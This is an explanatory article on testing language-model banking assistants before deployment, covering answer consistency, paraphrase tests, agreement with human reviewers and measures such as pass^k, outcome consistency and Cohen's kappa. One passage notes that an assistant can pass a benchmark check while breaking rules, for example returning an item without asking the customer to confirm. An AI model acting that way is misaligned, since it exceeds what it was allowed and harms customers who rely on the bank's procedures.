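# Testing language models for a specific job: consistency, agreement with human judgement, and the decision to deploy

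## What has to be known before a model is deployed

A large language model is a program that writes text a fragment at a time, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Banks and other firms now use such models as assistants that answer customers' questions, search internal documents and help staff with cases. Before deploying an assistant, a firm has to decide whether it is good enough for a particular job, and testing it for that job informs the decision. Two properties matter a great deal in this testing: whether the assistant gives the same answer when asked the same question again, and whether people who understand the field would accept that answer.

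### A question about a fixed-term account

A customer has put her savings into a fixed-term account, which pays a higher interest rate if she leaves the money there until an agreed date. Halfway through the term, she asks the bank's AI assistant, "Can I take my money out early?" The bank allows early withdrawal only in listed cases of hardship.

The UK bank OakNorth has similar terms. Before the account matures, the bank may release the money only in exceptional circumstances that the customer could not reasonably have foreseen. These include terminal illness, bankruptcy, insolvency and sequestration (the Scottish form of bankruptcy), but the terms explicitly exclude a house purchase. Every customer can also cancel within the first 14 days and get the deposit back without interest. So even at this bank a flat "no" is sometimes wrong, for example when the customer opened the account last week.

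The right answer is different at another bank. RBS lets a customer close a fixed-term account on 35 days' written notice, for a charge equal to the lower of the interest earned so far and 90 days' interest (*Can I withdraw money?*). In the United States, banks must generally charge a penalty when a customer takes money early from a certificate of deposit, the nearest American equivalent, according to the government help page *I cashed my certificate of deposit (CD) before it matured*. An assistant with a good general knowledge of banking could easily give the American answer to an OakNorth customer.

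### Accuracy, consistency and human-aligned judgement

Accuracy is the share of answers that match a correct answer settled in advance. Consistency is how similarly a system behaves when someone repeats a request or rewords it without changing its meaning. Human-aligned judgement is agreement between the system's answers and those of a stated group of people. The fixed-term question shows how easily a system can have one of these qualities without the others.

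Suppose the assistant tells every OakNorth customer who asks, however she words the question, that she can have her money now and will lose 90 days' interest. That answer is wrong every time, but a tester who only repeated the question would miss the error because the assistant is perfectly consistent.

An assistant can also be right most of the time and still be hard to use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system fails predictably on certain tasks or fails at random at the same rate. Say a bank asks ten different questions ten times each, and two assistants both get 80 of the 100 answers right. One of them always fails on the same two questions, about joint accounts and the 14-day window, and never on the rest. The bank can escalate those two questions to a member of staff and leave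 the other eight to the assistant. The other assistant gets every question wrong two times in ten, so the bank has no safe question to give it, and two customers with identical accounts may get opposite answers to the same question.

A customer can draw a false conclusion from a true statement, which is a concern for anyone designing an assistant. "You cannot make withdrawals during the fixed term" is true, apart from the exceptions, but a customer may still think he can close the account. This happened in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5097045*, a 2024 ruling from the body that settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms. A man had put £15,000 into a five-year account at Tandem Bank and wanted it back the following year. He said he understood that he could not withdraw money, but he wanted to close the account. He had found a sentence telling customers that they could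 cancel the service by closing their savings accounts, but had overlooked the rest of it, which made this subject to each account's terms. The ombudsman found the terms clear enough and rejected the complaint, since closing an account takes the money out of it.

UK banks have a legal reason to care about this. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, reinforces in *BCOBS 2 Communications and financial promotions* the principle that a firm must communicate in a way that is "clear, fair and not misleading". The FCA's *BCOBS 2 Annex 1 Form of Summary Box for Savings Accounts* also covers the fixed-term question. It prescribes a short summary with the heading "Can I withdraw money?", under which the firm must explain any conditions and consequences. A tester can start from that text when deciding what a good short answer looks like.

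### Whose judgement counts

A reference group is the people whose judgement counts as the standard in a given test. For a bank's assistant, the candidates are ordinary customers, domain experts such as experienced advisers or ombudsmen, and the bank itself, through its written policy. The policy records the judgement of the people who run the product at the time they wrote it.

All three differed in the Tandem case. The customer thought closing the account was different from withdrawing money. The written terms quoted by the ombudsman ruled out withdrawals except for financial hardship, which the bank would assess case by case. The ombudsman added that Tandem need only consider an exception if the customer's circumstances had changed after he opened the account, a condition that does not appear in the quoted passage. His medical condition was older than the account, so it did not help him.

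Different groups of reviewers may grade the same answer differently. For example, an assistant might tell a customer with a long-standing illness, "You can't withdraw during the term, but we look at financial hardship case by case." Someone checking the answer against the quoted terms would pass it. An expert who knows how such disputes end might fail it for encouraging a request that will probably be refused. The customer may be happy with it and start collecting medical letters. A result such as "90% of reviewers approved" therefore means little unless readers know who the reviewers were.

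Expert annotators and users also know different things. In a pilot evaluation of chat applications, the US standards agency NIST (2025) had expert annotators label the conversations, and separately gave the people who had used the applications questionnaires about how accurate the information seemed and whether they trusted the application. A bank customer can say whether she trusts an assistant, but she is badly placed to judge the accuracy of its answer, because she would need to know the fact she asked it for.

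A paraphrase test rewords a request without changing its meaning and checks whether the answer changes. But whether two requests mean the same thing depends on the reference group. The ombudsman would treat "Can I close my account early?" as a rewording of "Can I withdraw early?", but Tandem's customer would not. At OakNorth the two requests overlap but are not identical, because the bank may let a customer in hardship withdraw part of the balance instead of closing the account. Someone has to decide whether such pairs have the same meaning before a changed answer can count as an inconsistency.

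### What exactly is under test

Customers use an AI system, which includes more than the model people often speak of testing. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed how regulators, standards bodies and researchers use the terms "model" and "system". They define a model as its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, together with the specification for computing with them, and a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects them with any other parts.

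By this definition, the model does not include the bank's standing instructions to its assistant (the system prompt), its store of policy documents, or the settings that control how the software picks words. Filters that block unsuitable answers are a borderline case, because some contain trained parameters. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act draws a similar boundary, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

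OakNorth and RBS could both build assistants on the same model, but to answer the fixed-term question, one assistant would have to explain a narrow hardship exception and the other a notice period and a charge. A score for the model alone doesn't show whether either bank's assistant has the rule right.

Most published scores are for models and come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone can run different models on the same items and compare the results. (Some testers call a single set of items an "evaluation".) A general leaderboard ranks models publicly, either by their scores on broad tests or by votes from the general public. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) draw on their work validating AI applications for financial institutions and describe benchmarks as sampling instruments. Each benchmark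 samples tasks from a larger family, and the score is evidence about that family. A bank still has to check whether its own customers' questions belong to that family, because a high rank can mislead when they do not. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* similarly describes benchmarks as useful when time, expertise or money is short, but unable to meet every objective.

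A deployment decision is the choice to approve, restrict or refuse a system for a particular use. This fits NIST's use of "validation" to mean confirmation by objective evidence that something meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". When the use changes, the old evidence may no longer be enough. If branch staff consult the assistant with the account terms open beside them, a wrong answer may delay them by a minute. On the public website, the same answer could lead a customer to promise a seller money that she cannot get. If the assistant can close accounts itself, the bank also needs to know how it acts, including whether it checks for evidence of hardship before closing an account.

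### Why the same question can get two answers

Assistants built on language models often return different outputs for the same input, though most people expect a computer program to be consistent. The causes lie in different parts of the system.

The best-known reason a model gives different answers to the same question is sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the software draws a token at random using those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, and at a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token. If the model gives "No" a 70% chance of opening the answer and "Yes" a 30% chance, and the temperature leaves those probabilities unchanged, about three in ten customers will see a reply that begins with "Yes". The rest of the reply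 will tend to follow from that first word. A bank cannot always lower the temperature to reduce this variation. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer offers sampling settings.

Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee that a model will repeat its answers. Computers store numbers at limited precision and round as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes the common explanation that answers vary because the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. It reports that the calculations behind an answer typically contain no step whose result depends on which core finishes first, and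 that a server given exactly the same set of requests will return exactly the same outputs.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size, which can cause small rounding differences. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the model picks. Another user's question about mortgages, arriving at the same moment, can therefore alter the answer to a question about a fixed-term account, even though no information passes between the two conversations. Engineers can write the calculations so that batch size doesn't affect the order, though this can make them somewhat slower.

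Many bank assistants also rely on retrieval, which means looking up passages in a document store and giving them to the model before it answers. The answer then depends on which passages the search finds and in what order. In OakNorth's terms, for example, clause 1.5, on withdrawals, gives "financial difficulties" as an example of hardship and refers the reader to section 4 for more, but section 4 is about the 14-day right to cancel. Section 5 contains the test of whether the customer could have foreseen the event and the list of named cases. A shorter version in OakNorth's *Can I withdraw my funds before maturity* mentions terminal illness, bankruptcy or "another exceptional circumstance". A customer who has lost her job could get an encouraging answer if the search finds clause 1.5 first and a guarded one if it finds section 5 first, and that might depend on whether she typed "withdraw"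 or "close".

Rabanser and colleagues would call that last problem a lack of robustness. They use "consistency" only for repeated runs under identical conditions, and "robustness" for stability when the wording of a request changes or a database returns the same fields in another order. The distinction is useful for finding the cause of a fault, but the customer with two conflicting answers has the same problem in either case.

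The slowest source of variation is a change to the model behind the assistant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a provider may alter its configuration, or store the parameters at lower precision, in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores. An announced upgrade can also cause problems. Payzun and colleagues note that a newer model may do better on benchmarks while changing what it refuses to answer or how sensitive it is to the wording of its instructions. They want banks to treat any replacement as a controlled change and to rerun the tests on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk situations. A hundred repeats in one afternoon can reveal the effects of sampling, but not those of an update the provider makes three months later.

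### Which evidence answers which question

The bank needs several kinds of evidence, because each answers a different question about the customer's request.

| Evidence | What it can tell the bank about the fixed-term question |
|---|---|
| Repeats and paraphrase tests | Does the customer get the same answer if she asks again, or asks in other words? |
| Comparisons with human judgement | Would customers or banking experts accept the answer, and do they agree with one another? |
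| Simulated customers and banks | Does the assistant still apply the rule after several turns, when the customer adds details or asks it to act? |
| General rankings set against results in the domain | Does the model at the top of a public list also do best on questions like this one? |
| Audits of public chatbots and records of live systems | What have assistants told people outside the laboratory, and what happened next? |

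Several of these methods produce more answers than people can read, so testers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge needs testing too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check the judge's grades against human judgements on a representative sample, so testers must again choose a reference group. A bank's records of its own live system exist only once customers have started using it, so the bank has to base its first decision to give customers access on the other kinds of evidence.

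## How consistency and agreement are calculated

To score an assistant's consistency across runs, a tester first has to decide which differences between its replies count. Measuring how well a model judge's verdicts agree with a person's takes another calculation that accounts for chance, because two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time by luck.

### What counts as the same answer

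Suppose an RBS customer asks whether she can have her money early, and the assistant gives the right notice period: "Yes, with 35 days' notice." The table compares that reply with three others the assistant might give on another run, by standards ranging from strict to loose.

| Other reply | Identical text? | Normalised edit distance | Same figures? | Same meaning? | Same decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
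| "Yes, if you give 35 days' notice." | No | 0.30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Yes, with 30 days' notice." | No | 0.04 | No | No | Yes |
| "Yes, without 35 days' notice." | No | 0.10 | Yes | No | Yes |

The strictest standard is identical text, where two replies match only if every character is the same. A bank needs this when a rule or an auditor fixes the wording. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested models on financial tasks, including one that required a disclaimer to match a template exactly. They argue that regulators want proof of identical output more generally, and that auditors may reject a system whose replies differ by even small edits. But the regulators' phrases they quote are less strict. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, asks for "consistent and traceable decision-making", which a bank could arguably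 achieve with replies that vary in wording but never in the decision. Identical text is too strict a standard for ordinary customer service because it fails replies that differ only in harmless rewording, like those in the top row of the table.

When testers count identical replies, consistency can be calculated as the share of replies that match the most common one, or as the share of all possible pairs that match. If five of ten replies are the same and each of the other five is unique, the first method gives 50%, while the second gives 22%, because only 10 of the 45 pairs match.

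Normalised edit distance measures how far apart two texts are:

normalised edit distance = (fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other) ÷ (length of the longer text)

Identical texts score 0 and texts with nothing in common score 1. The measure takes very little computation and suits text that should hardly vary, such as standard letters. But it is misleading for the three replies in the table, because the harmless rewording is furthest from the original, at 0.30, and the wrong notice period is closest, at 0.04. Serious errors in banking are often as short as a digit or the word "not".

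Comparing the facts and figures in replies catches a wrong digit. Khatchadourian and Franco extract the documents each reply cites and the numbers it contains, remove commas and put percentages into a common form. They record "factual drift" if the citations differ or if a number differs by more than 5%. They take this tolerance from what accountants treat as material, meaning large enough to matter to someone reading the accounts. A bank needs a check like this for any reply that gives rates, dates or charges, but with a different tolerance. A 5% margin may be fine for a profit figure, but it would count 34 days as matching 35, and a customer who gives 34 days' notice has not given enough. At any tolerance, the check would miss the error in "Yes, without 35 days' notice", which contains the right number but gets the rule wrong.

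Customers mostly care whether two replies mean the same thing. A paraphrase test has to compare meanings, because a reworded question will often get a reworded answer. This standard is the hardest to apply, because the result depends on the reference group, as in the Tandem Bank dispute. It also leaves out what the assistant does. The assistant could give two customers the same explanation and then close only one of their accounts.

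The loosest standard ignores wording and compares only the decision or action. A bank needs it whenever the assistant approves, refuses or carries out something. Khatchadourian and Franco count "decision flips", where a yes-or-no outcome changes between runs. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test in which simulated customers deal with a shop or an airline. Whatever course the conversation takes, the test compares the database at the end with the one correct end state. It also searches the assistant's messages for information the customer asked for, such as the amount of a refund.

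As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an assistant can pass this check and still break the rules, for example by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm. An assistant can also fail the check after acting correctly. In *Bank-World*, a benchmark of 50 tasks at two simulated banks, Rupawalla (2026) describes a trial run in which a customer was owed $204 and an AI agent posted credits of $121 and $83 instead of a single payment. Both ways are correct, but a strict comparison of the two databases would find a difference. In the table, all three replies agree on "yes", though two of them give the customer the wrong rule about notice.

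A bank that has to explain how its assistant reached a result can also compare the steps the assistant took. Rabanser and colleagues measure the edit distance between sequences of actions, and separately compare how often each type of action occurs. Suppose the assistant checks the customer's identity, reads the terms and closes the account on one run, but reads the terms before checking identity on another. The frequencies are identical, but the edit distance is 2/3 because two of the three steps differ. Princeton University's *Methodology*, which documents these measures, limits both comparisons to successful runs because failed runs may vary for unrelated reasons.

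### Automatic checks of meaning

Ten replies to each of 200 questions make 9,000 pairs of replies to the same question. Most banks won't pay people to read that many, so testers want a program to check whether two replies mean the same thing.

An older shortcut for comparing two answers is to measure how much their wording overlaps. A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and converts its length into a score between 0 and 1. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes earlier work that marked an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score against a reference answer was above 0.3, and notes that this rule may miss acronyms. A bank would have this problem with "CD" and "certificate of deposit". *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The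 early Polish state" and "Poland", which were equivalent answers to the question but score zero because they share no words.

Other programs are trained classifiers. A paraphrase classifier estimates whether two texts are equivalent, and an entailment classifier estimates whether one text must be true if the other is. To get a consistency score from any of these, a tester averages the similarity s over all pairs of m replies:

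consistency = sum of s(reply i, reply j) over all pairs with i ≠ j ÷ (m × (m − 1))

The sum includes each pair in both directions, which matters because entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "You can withdraw if you are bankrupt or terminally ill" entails "You can withdraw if you are terminally ill", but the second does not entail the first.

*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about a prompting method that makes a model's answers to reworded questions more alike, but it also compares three of these measures with human labels. Three volunteers labelled 100 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent. The rank correlation with their labels was 0.73 for entailment, 0.55 for the paraphrase classifier and 0.26 for ROUGE-L, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The researchers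 also tried BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning in context. It gave similarly high values for every model, so it was little use for telling consistent models from inconsistent ones.

These numbers are a weak guide for a bank today because the answers came from text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, and the questions tested general knowledge.

In a larger check, *Estimating LLM Consistency* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that word overlap, which did badly in the Chain of Guidance study, correlated with human ratings nearly as strongly as the best alternative. Three small open models each answered about a third of 100 prompts, ten times per prompt. The researchers recruited 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of replies were in meaning, on a six-point scale. At least five people rated each pair, and the researchers dropped the highest and lowest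 ratings before averaging. Over all pairs, the correlation with human ratings was 0.73 for ROUGE and 0.74 for BLEU, another word-overlap measure. It was 0.71 for BERTScore and 0.75 for a measure that compares numerical representations of whole sentences.

The difference probably comes from the prompts and replies in each study. Raj and colleagues reworded their questions, while Wu and colleagues repeated identical prompts. About a quarter of the replies Wu and colleagues collected were exact repeats of others, and many were short. When two replies to the same prompt share most of their words, they usually share their meaning too, so even a crude measure works well.

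Half of the prompts in Wu and colleagues' study were questions about a short story, and the other half were requests real people had typed into chatbots. For two of the three models, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.91 on the story questions but only 0.58 to 0.70 on the real requests. The third model's correlations were mediocre on both. Bank customers' messages look much more like the real requests. Wu and colleagues recommend using human ratings more widely, and a bank can at least collect a few hundred ratings of its own replies before relying on an automatic measure.

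Many testers now use a model judge instead. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* cites earlier work that found 98% agreement between people and such a judge. The paper also compares a small judge with a much larger one, and their accuracy differed by only 1.4% on average. The small judge was usually stricter and tended to reject correct answers with unusual wording.

A paraphrase test also needs a check that the reworded questions still mean the same thing. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that five annotators judged whether the questions in each of 1,072 pairs, drawn from three benchmarks, could be used interchangeably. They agreed with the automatic check on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. The annotators reviewed wordings that the automatic check had kept, so the result shows that few bad rewordings got through, but not how many good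 ones it discarded. If the discarded good ones were more unusual, the test questions would be easier than those real customers ask.

### From repeated runs to one score

A tester first defines success, then scores each run as a pass or a fail. Suppose two assistants each attempt four requests, eight times per request. Assistant A succeeds every time on three requests and never on the fourth, while Assistant B succeeds six times on each request. Both succeed in 24 of 32 runs, or 75%.

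| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 75% | 75% |
| pass^4 | 75% | 21.4% |
| pass@8 | 75% | 100% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.25 |

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") for work such as customer service, where an assistant has to get the same task right again and again. It is the chance that all of k attempts succeed. If c of the n runs on a task were successes, the estimate is

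pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For assistant B, there are 70 ways to choose four runs out of eight, and 15 of those choices contain only successes. 15 ÷ 70 is 21.4%, and all four requests give the same result. For A, three requests give 100% and one gives 0%, so the mean is 75%.

If someone repeated the whole test many times, the estimates from counting combinations would average out to the true chance. Raising B's success rate of 6/8 to the fourth power is simpler and gives 31.6%, but with so few runs this method gives estimates that are too high on average.

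The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − mean over tasks of C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

B looks better than A on pass@8. It manages every request at least once in eight tries, so it scores 100%, whereas A never manages the fourth request. Pass@8 is useful when someone can easily check the attempts and keep a good one, as programmers do when they run tests on generated code. It is less useful for a bank customer, who gets one answer and usually can't check it.

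The same reversal happens with real models. On the Bank-World tasks in which a simulated employee supplies information and changes instructions along the way, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 each completed 73 of 200 attempts, or 36.5%. A bank that looked only at this average would think the two were equally good. Gemini had the higher pass^4, at 10.2% compared with 3.1% for Grok. But Grok had the higher pass@8, completing 22 of the 25 tasks (88%) at least once in eight attempts, compared with 19 (76%) for Gemini.

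Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, outcome consistency, which gives credit for repeating a result whether it is a success or a failure. If p is the share of runs on a task that succeed, then

outcome consistency = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)², which is 1 when every run agrees and 0 when half succeed and half fail. For B, p is 0.75 on each request, so the score is 0.5² = 0.25. A scores 1 because it always succeeds on three requests and always fails on the fourth.

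If two customers make the same request, the chance that both get the same outcome is p² + (1 − p)², which is 62.5% for B. Coin tosses would give 50%. Outcome consistency rescales the range from 50% to 100% so that it runs from 0 to 1, which gives B a score of 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's assistant that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five. Its outcome consistency on that request would be 0.04, hardly better than tossing a coin.

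An earlier preprint used a different formula, so anyone comparing published scores needs to know which formula produced them. The earlier formula divided by p(1 − p), the variance at the assistant's own success rate, while the corrected one divides by 0.25. Princeton University's methodology page gives the earlier version. With that formula, any task with mixed results scores slightly below zero, and the software raises the score to zero. A task that an assistant solves seven times out of eight therefore gets the same score as one it solves four times out of eight, and B would get 0 instead of 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues correct the mistake in the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, and thank the readers who spotted it. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also divides by 0.25.

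Real tests have also found perfect consistency with poor accuracy. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Accurate, yet inconsistent?*, trained language models to classify pairs of sentences, then changed the inputs in ways that could not affect the meaning, such as swapping the order of two labelled sentences. On a task about spotting paraphrases, the small model Electra-small labelled every pair "equivalent", which made it 100% consistent but only 68.4% accurate. Five human annotators who did a sample of the task were less consistent than the model, at 91.9% when the sentences were swapped. A bank's assistant that answered every question with "Please call us" could also be perfectly consistent despite poor accuracy.

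pass^k is usually the better main number for a bank to report, since it gives no credit for repeated failure. Outcome consistency is more useful for diagnosis. A modest average success rate with high outcome consistency, like A's, suggests that the same requests fail repeatedly, and the bank should escalate those requests.

Both measures depend on the runs being independent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formulas for pass^k and pass@k assume that earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones. If the assistant closes the test account on one run, the next run is a different task, so the tester has to reset the account each time. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds that runs can share hidden conditions, such as a common prompt template or stored data from an earlier run. Shared conditions make successes and failures cluster, which raises pass^k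 and lowers pass@k compared with independent runs with the same average success rate.

Differences in difficulty between tasks have the same effect, so nobody can calculate pass^k from a published average alone. A bank that knew only that A averaged 75% might raise that to the fourth power and expect a pass^4 of 31.6%, when the true figure is 75%.

Testers also use simpler summaries. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by average success, to show how much of an assistant's success rate remains when all k attempts must succeed. With k = 4, A gets 1 and B gets 0.29. But an assistant that always solves one request in a hundred and never solves the others would also get 1, so the ratio means little without the average. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves, then compares two settings with McNemar's test, which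 uses only the tasks that moved into or out of the "always" group. If an update to the bank's assistant moves twelve requests out of that group and four into it, the average may barely change, but the test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven.

Averages can also hide changes in a paraphrase test. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to wording as

prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded requests ÷ accuracy on the original requests, with a maximum of 1

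If the assistant gets questions 1 and 2 of ten wrong with the original wording, and questions 3 and 4 wrong with the new wording, its accuracy is 80% both times. Prompt robustness is then a perfect 1, even though rewording changed the result on four questions. A bank should also count the changed answers question by question.

Some graders give marks instead of a pass or a fail, and then a tester needs to know how much of the difference between two versions of an assistant is noise. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* uses the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in single-run scores that comes from real differences between the versions. Averaging n runs makes the comparison more dependable:

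reliability of the average = n × ICC ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

If half of the variation between single runs reflects real differences, one run has a reliability of 0.5 and the average of four runs has a reliability of 0.8. A separate calculation gives the number of runs a bank needs before it can decide.

### Agreement between raters

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose a human expert and a model judge each accept or reject the same 100 answers from the bank's assistant.

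| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Human rejects | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 85 + 3 = 88 replies, so agreement is 88%, but the judge rejected only three of the ten replies that the expert rejected. If the bank used this judge to screen replies before customers saw them, seven out of ten bad replies would get through.

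Agreement is high because both raters accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by working out how often they would agree if each kept the same acceptance rate but handed out verdicts at random. The human accepts 90% and the judge 92%, so both would accept by chance 0.90 × 0.92 = 82.8% of the time. Both would reject 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.8% of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 83.6%, and

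kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) = (0.88 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A judge that accepted every reply would agree with the human 90% of the time, more often than the judge in the example, but its kappa would be 0. Kappa is also 0 between the correct labels and those of the classifier that labelled every pair "equivalent".

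Percentage agreement also depends heavily on the mix of good and bad replies in the sample. If the same judge rated 90 good replies and 90 bad ones, with the same error rates as before, it would accept 85 of the good replies and reject 27 of the bad ones. Agreement would fall from 88% to 62%. Kappa would fall only from 0.27 to 0.24, though in other cases it can change a good deal when the mix changes.

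In Bank-World, two model judges graded the same attempts. They agreed on 97.0% of the requirements they assessed in the first set of tasks, with a kappa of 0.863, and on 96.4% in the second, with a kappa of 0.884. The second set has the higher kappa despite its lower agreement because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which was about 78% in the first set and about 69% in the second. Rupawalla warns that agreement between judges does not show that a grade is correct.

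Kappa gives wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected replies the same weight. The judge in the example wrongly accepted seven replies and wrongly rejected five, and kappa would be the same if those numbers were swapped. For the bank, a wrongly accepted reply may cost a customer money, while a wrongly rejected one may take a few minutes of staff time. A report on a judge should therefore give the share of bad replies that it catches and the share of its rejections that are right (three out of eight in this example).

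When raters compare two answers and may call them equal, the agreement rate depends on how ties are counted. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and model judges compare pairs of research ideas. One of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave exactly the same verdict as the human raters in 63.7% of cases. The figure rises to 90.0% if agreement also includes cases where one rater chose a winner and the other called a tie. Two human annotators gave the same verdict in only 44.0% of cases, so a model that perfectly imitated one person would still often have disagreed with another. Without a figure for agreement between people, it is hard to tell whether 63.7% is poor or about as good as can be expected.

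With more than two raters, testers often use Fleiss' kappa. For each answer, it finds the share of rater pairs that agree. If three experts vote two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the answer scores one third. These scores are averaged over all answers and then corrected for chance as in Cohen's kappa, using the overall share of each verdict. The three volunteers in the Chain of Guidance study had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.9, so their labels were at least consistent with one another.

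Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job, and copes with missing ratings and with different kinds of scale:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) uses alpha to measure agreement among three human experts. It also calculates alpha for a model by treating the scores from several differently worded instructions as if they came from separate raters. The model's alpha was somewhat higher than the experts', but it is closer to a measure of one person's consistency when asked the same question several times than of agreement among people who each bring their own knowledge.

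On an ordered scale, such as marks from 1 to 5, a rater who gives 4 where another gives 5 is nearly right, but ordinary kappa counts this as a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa makes near misses cheaper:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

In the common quadratic version of weighted kappa, the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the distance between the two scores. On a five-point scale, a gap of one point receives a sixteenth of the penalty for a gap of four. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) shows how much difference this weighting can make. A model judge grouped lists of five answers by meaning and scored how closely the answers in each list agreed, and two experts did the same for 100 lists. The judge matched the experts' agreed score exactly in 66% of cases and came within one point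 in 91%, and the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.79.

That leniency can be wrong for a bank. If 3 means "fit to send to a customer" and 2 means "not fit", a one-point difference determines whether the reply is sent. The bank should convert the marks to accept or reject at its own cut-off and compute agreement again.

Correlation is an even looser measure of agreement. If an expert gives four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the judge marks every reply one point too high. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore reports correlation together with the average size of the error and its direction.

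A judge's agreement with itself is calculated separately from its agreement with people, because a judge can give the same wrong mark every time. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model judge marked passages in AI-generated stories written for five African communities. The researchers ran the judge three times and measured the overlap between sets of marked passages with F1, which is 1 when two sets match completely and 0 when they share nothing. The judge's F1 averaged 0.78 between its own runs. Its F1 against the passages human annotators had marked, under strict matching, was 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for Xhosa.

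## Experiments that repeat or reword the same request

A tester can measure consistency without involving customers by sending a system the same request many times, or in different words, and comparing the replies. Experimental results so far conflict on whether small models are more consistent than large ones, and this affects which model a bank should buy.

### Identical replies on three financial tasks

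Khatchadourian and Franco, who work for IBM, tested five models on three tasks. The models answered questions about the 2024 annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, wrote short client messages containing a fixed disclaimer, and turned plain-English questions into database queries. Each model did each task 16 times at a temperature of zero and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The researchers fixed the random seed and sorted the retrieved passages by a set rule so that their order could not vary between runs.

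The table gives the share of identical replies. The number in most of the models' names is their size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Annual reports, temperature 0 | Annual reports, temperature 0.2 | Client messages, temperature 0 | Database queries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56.3% | 100% | 100% |
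| Mistral Medium | 56.3% | 25% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The score for GPT-OSS-120B equals two out of 16 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36.0%. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters suit all regulated tasks, and label the 120-billion-parameter class "non-compliant".

The gap between GPT-OSS-120B and the two small models is far too large to be due to chance, but the study can't show that size caused it. Only one model is in the 120-billion-parameter class, and all five come from different companies, so they differ in design and training as well as size. The scores follow model size only on the annual reports at temperature zero. On database queries, a 70-billion-parameter model did as well as the small ones, and on the annual reports at temperature 0.2, Qwen fell to the same score as Llama.

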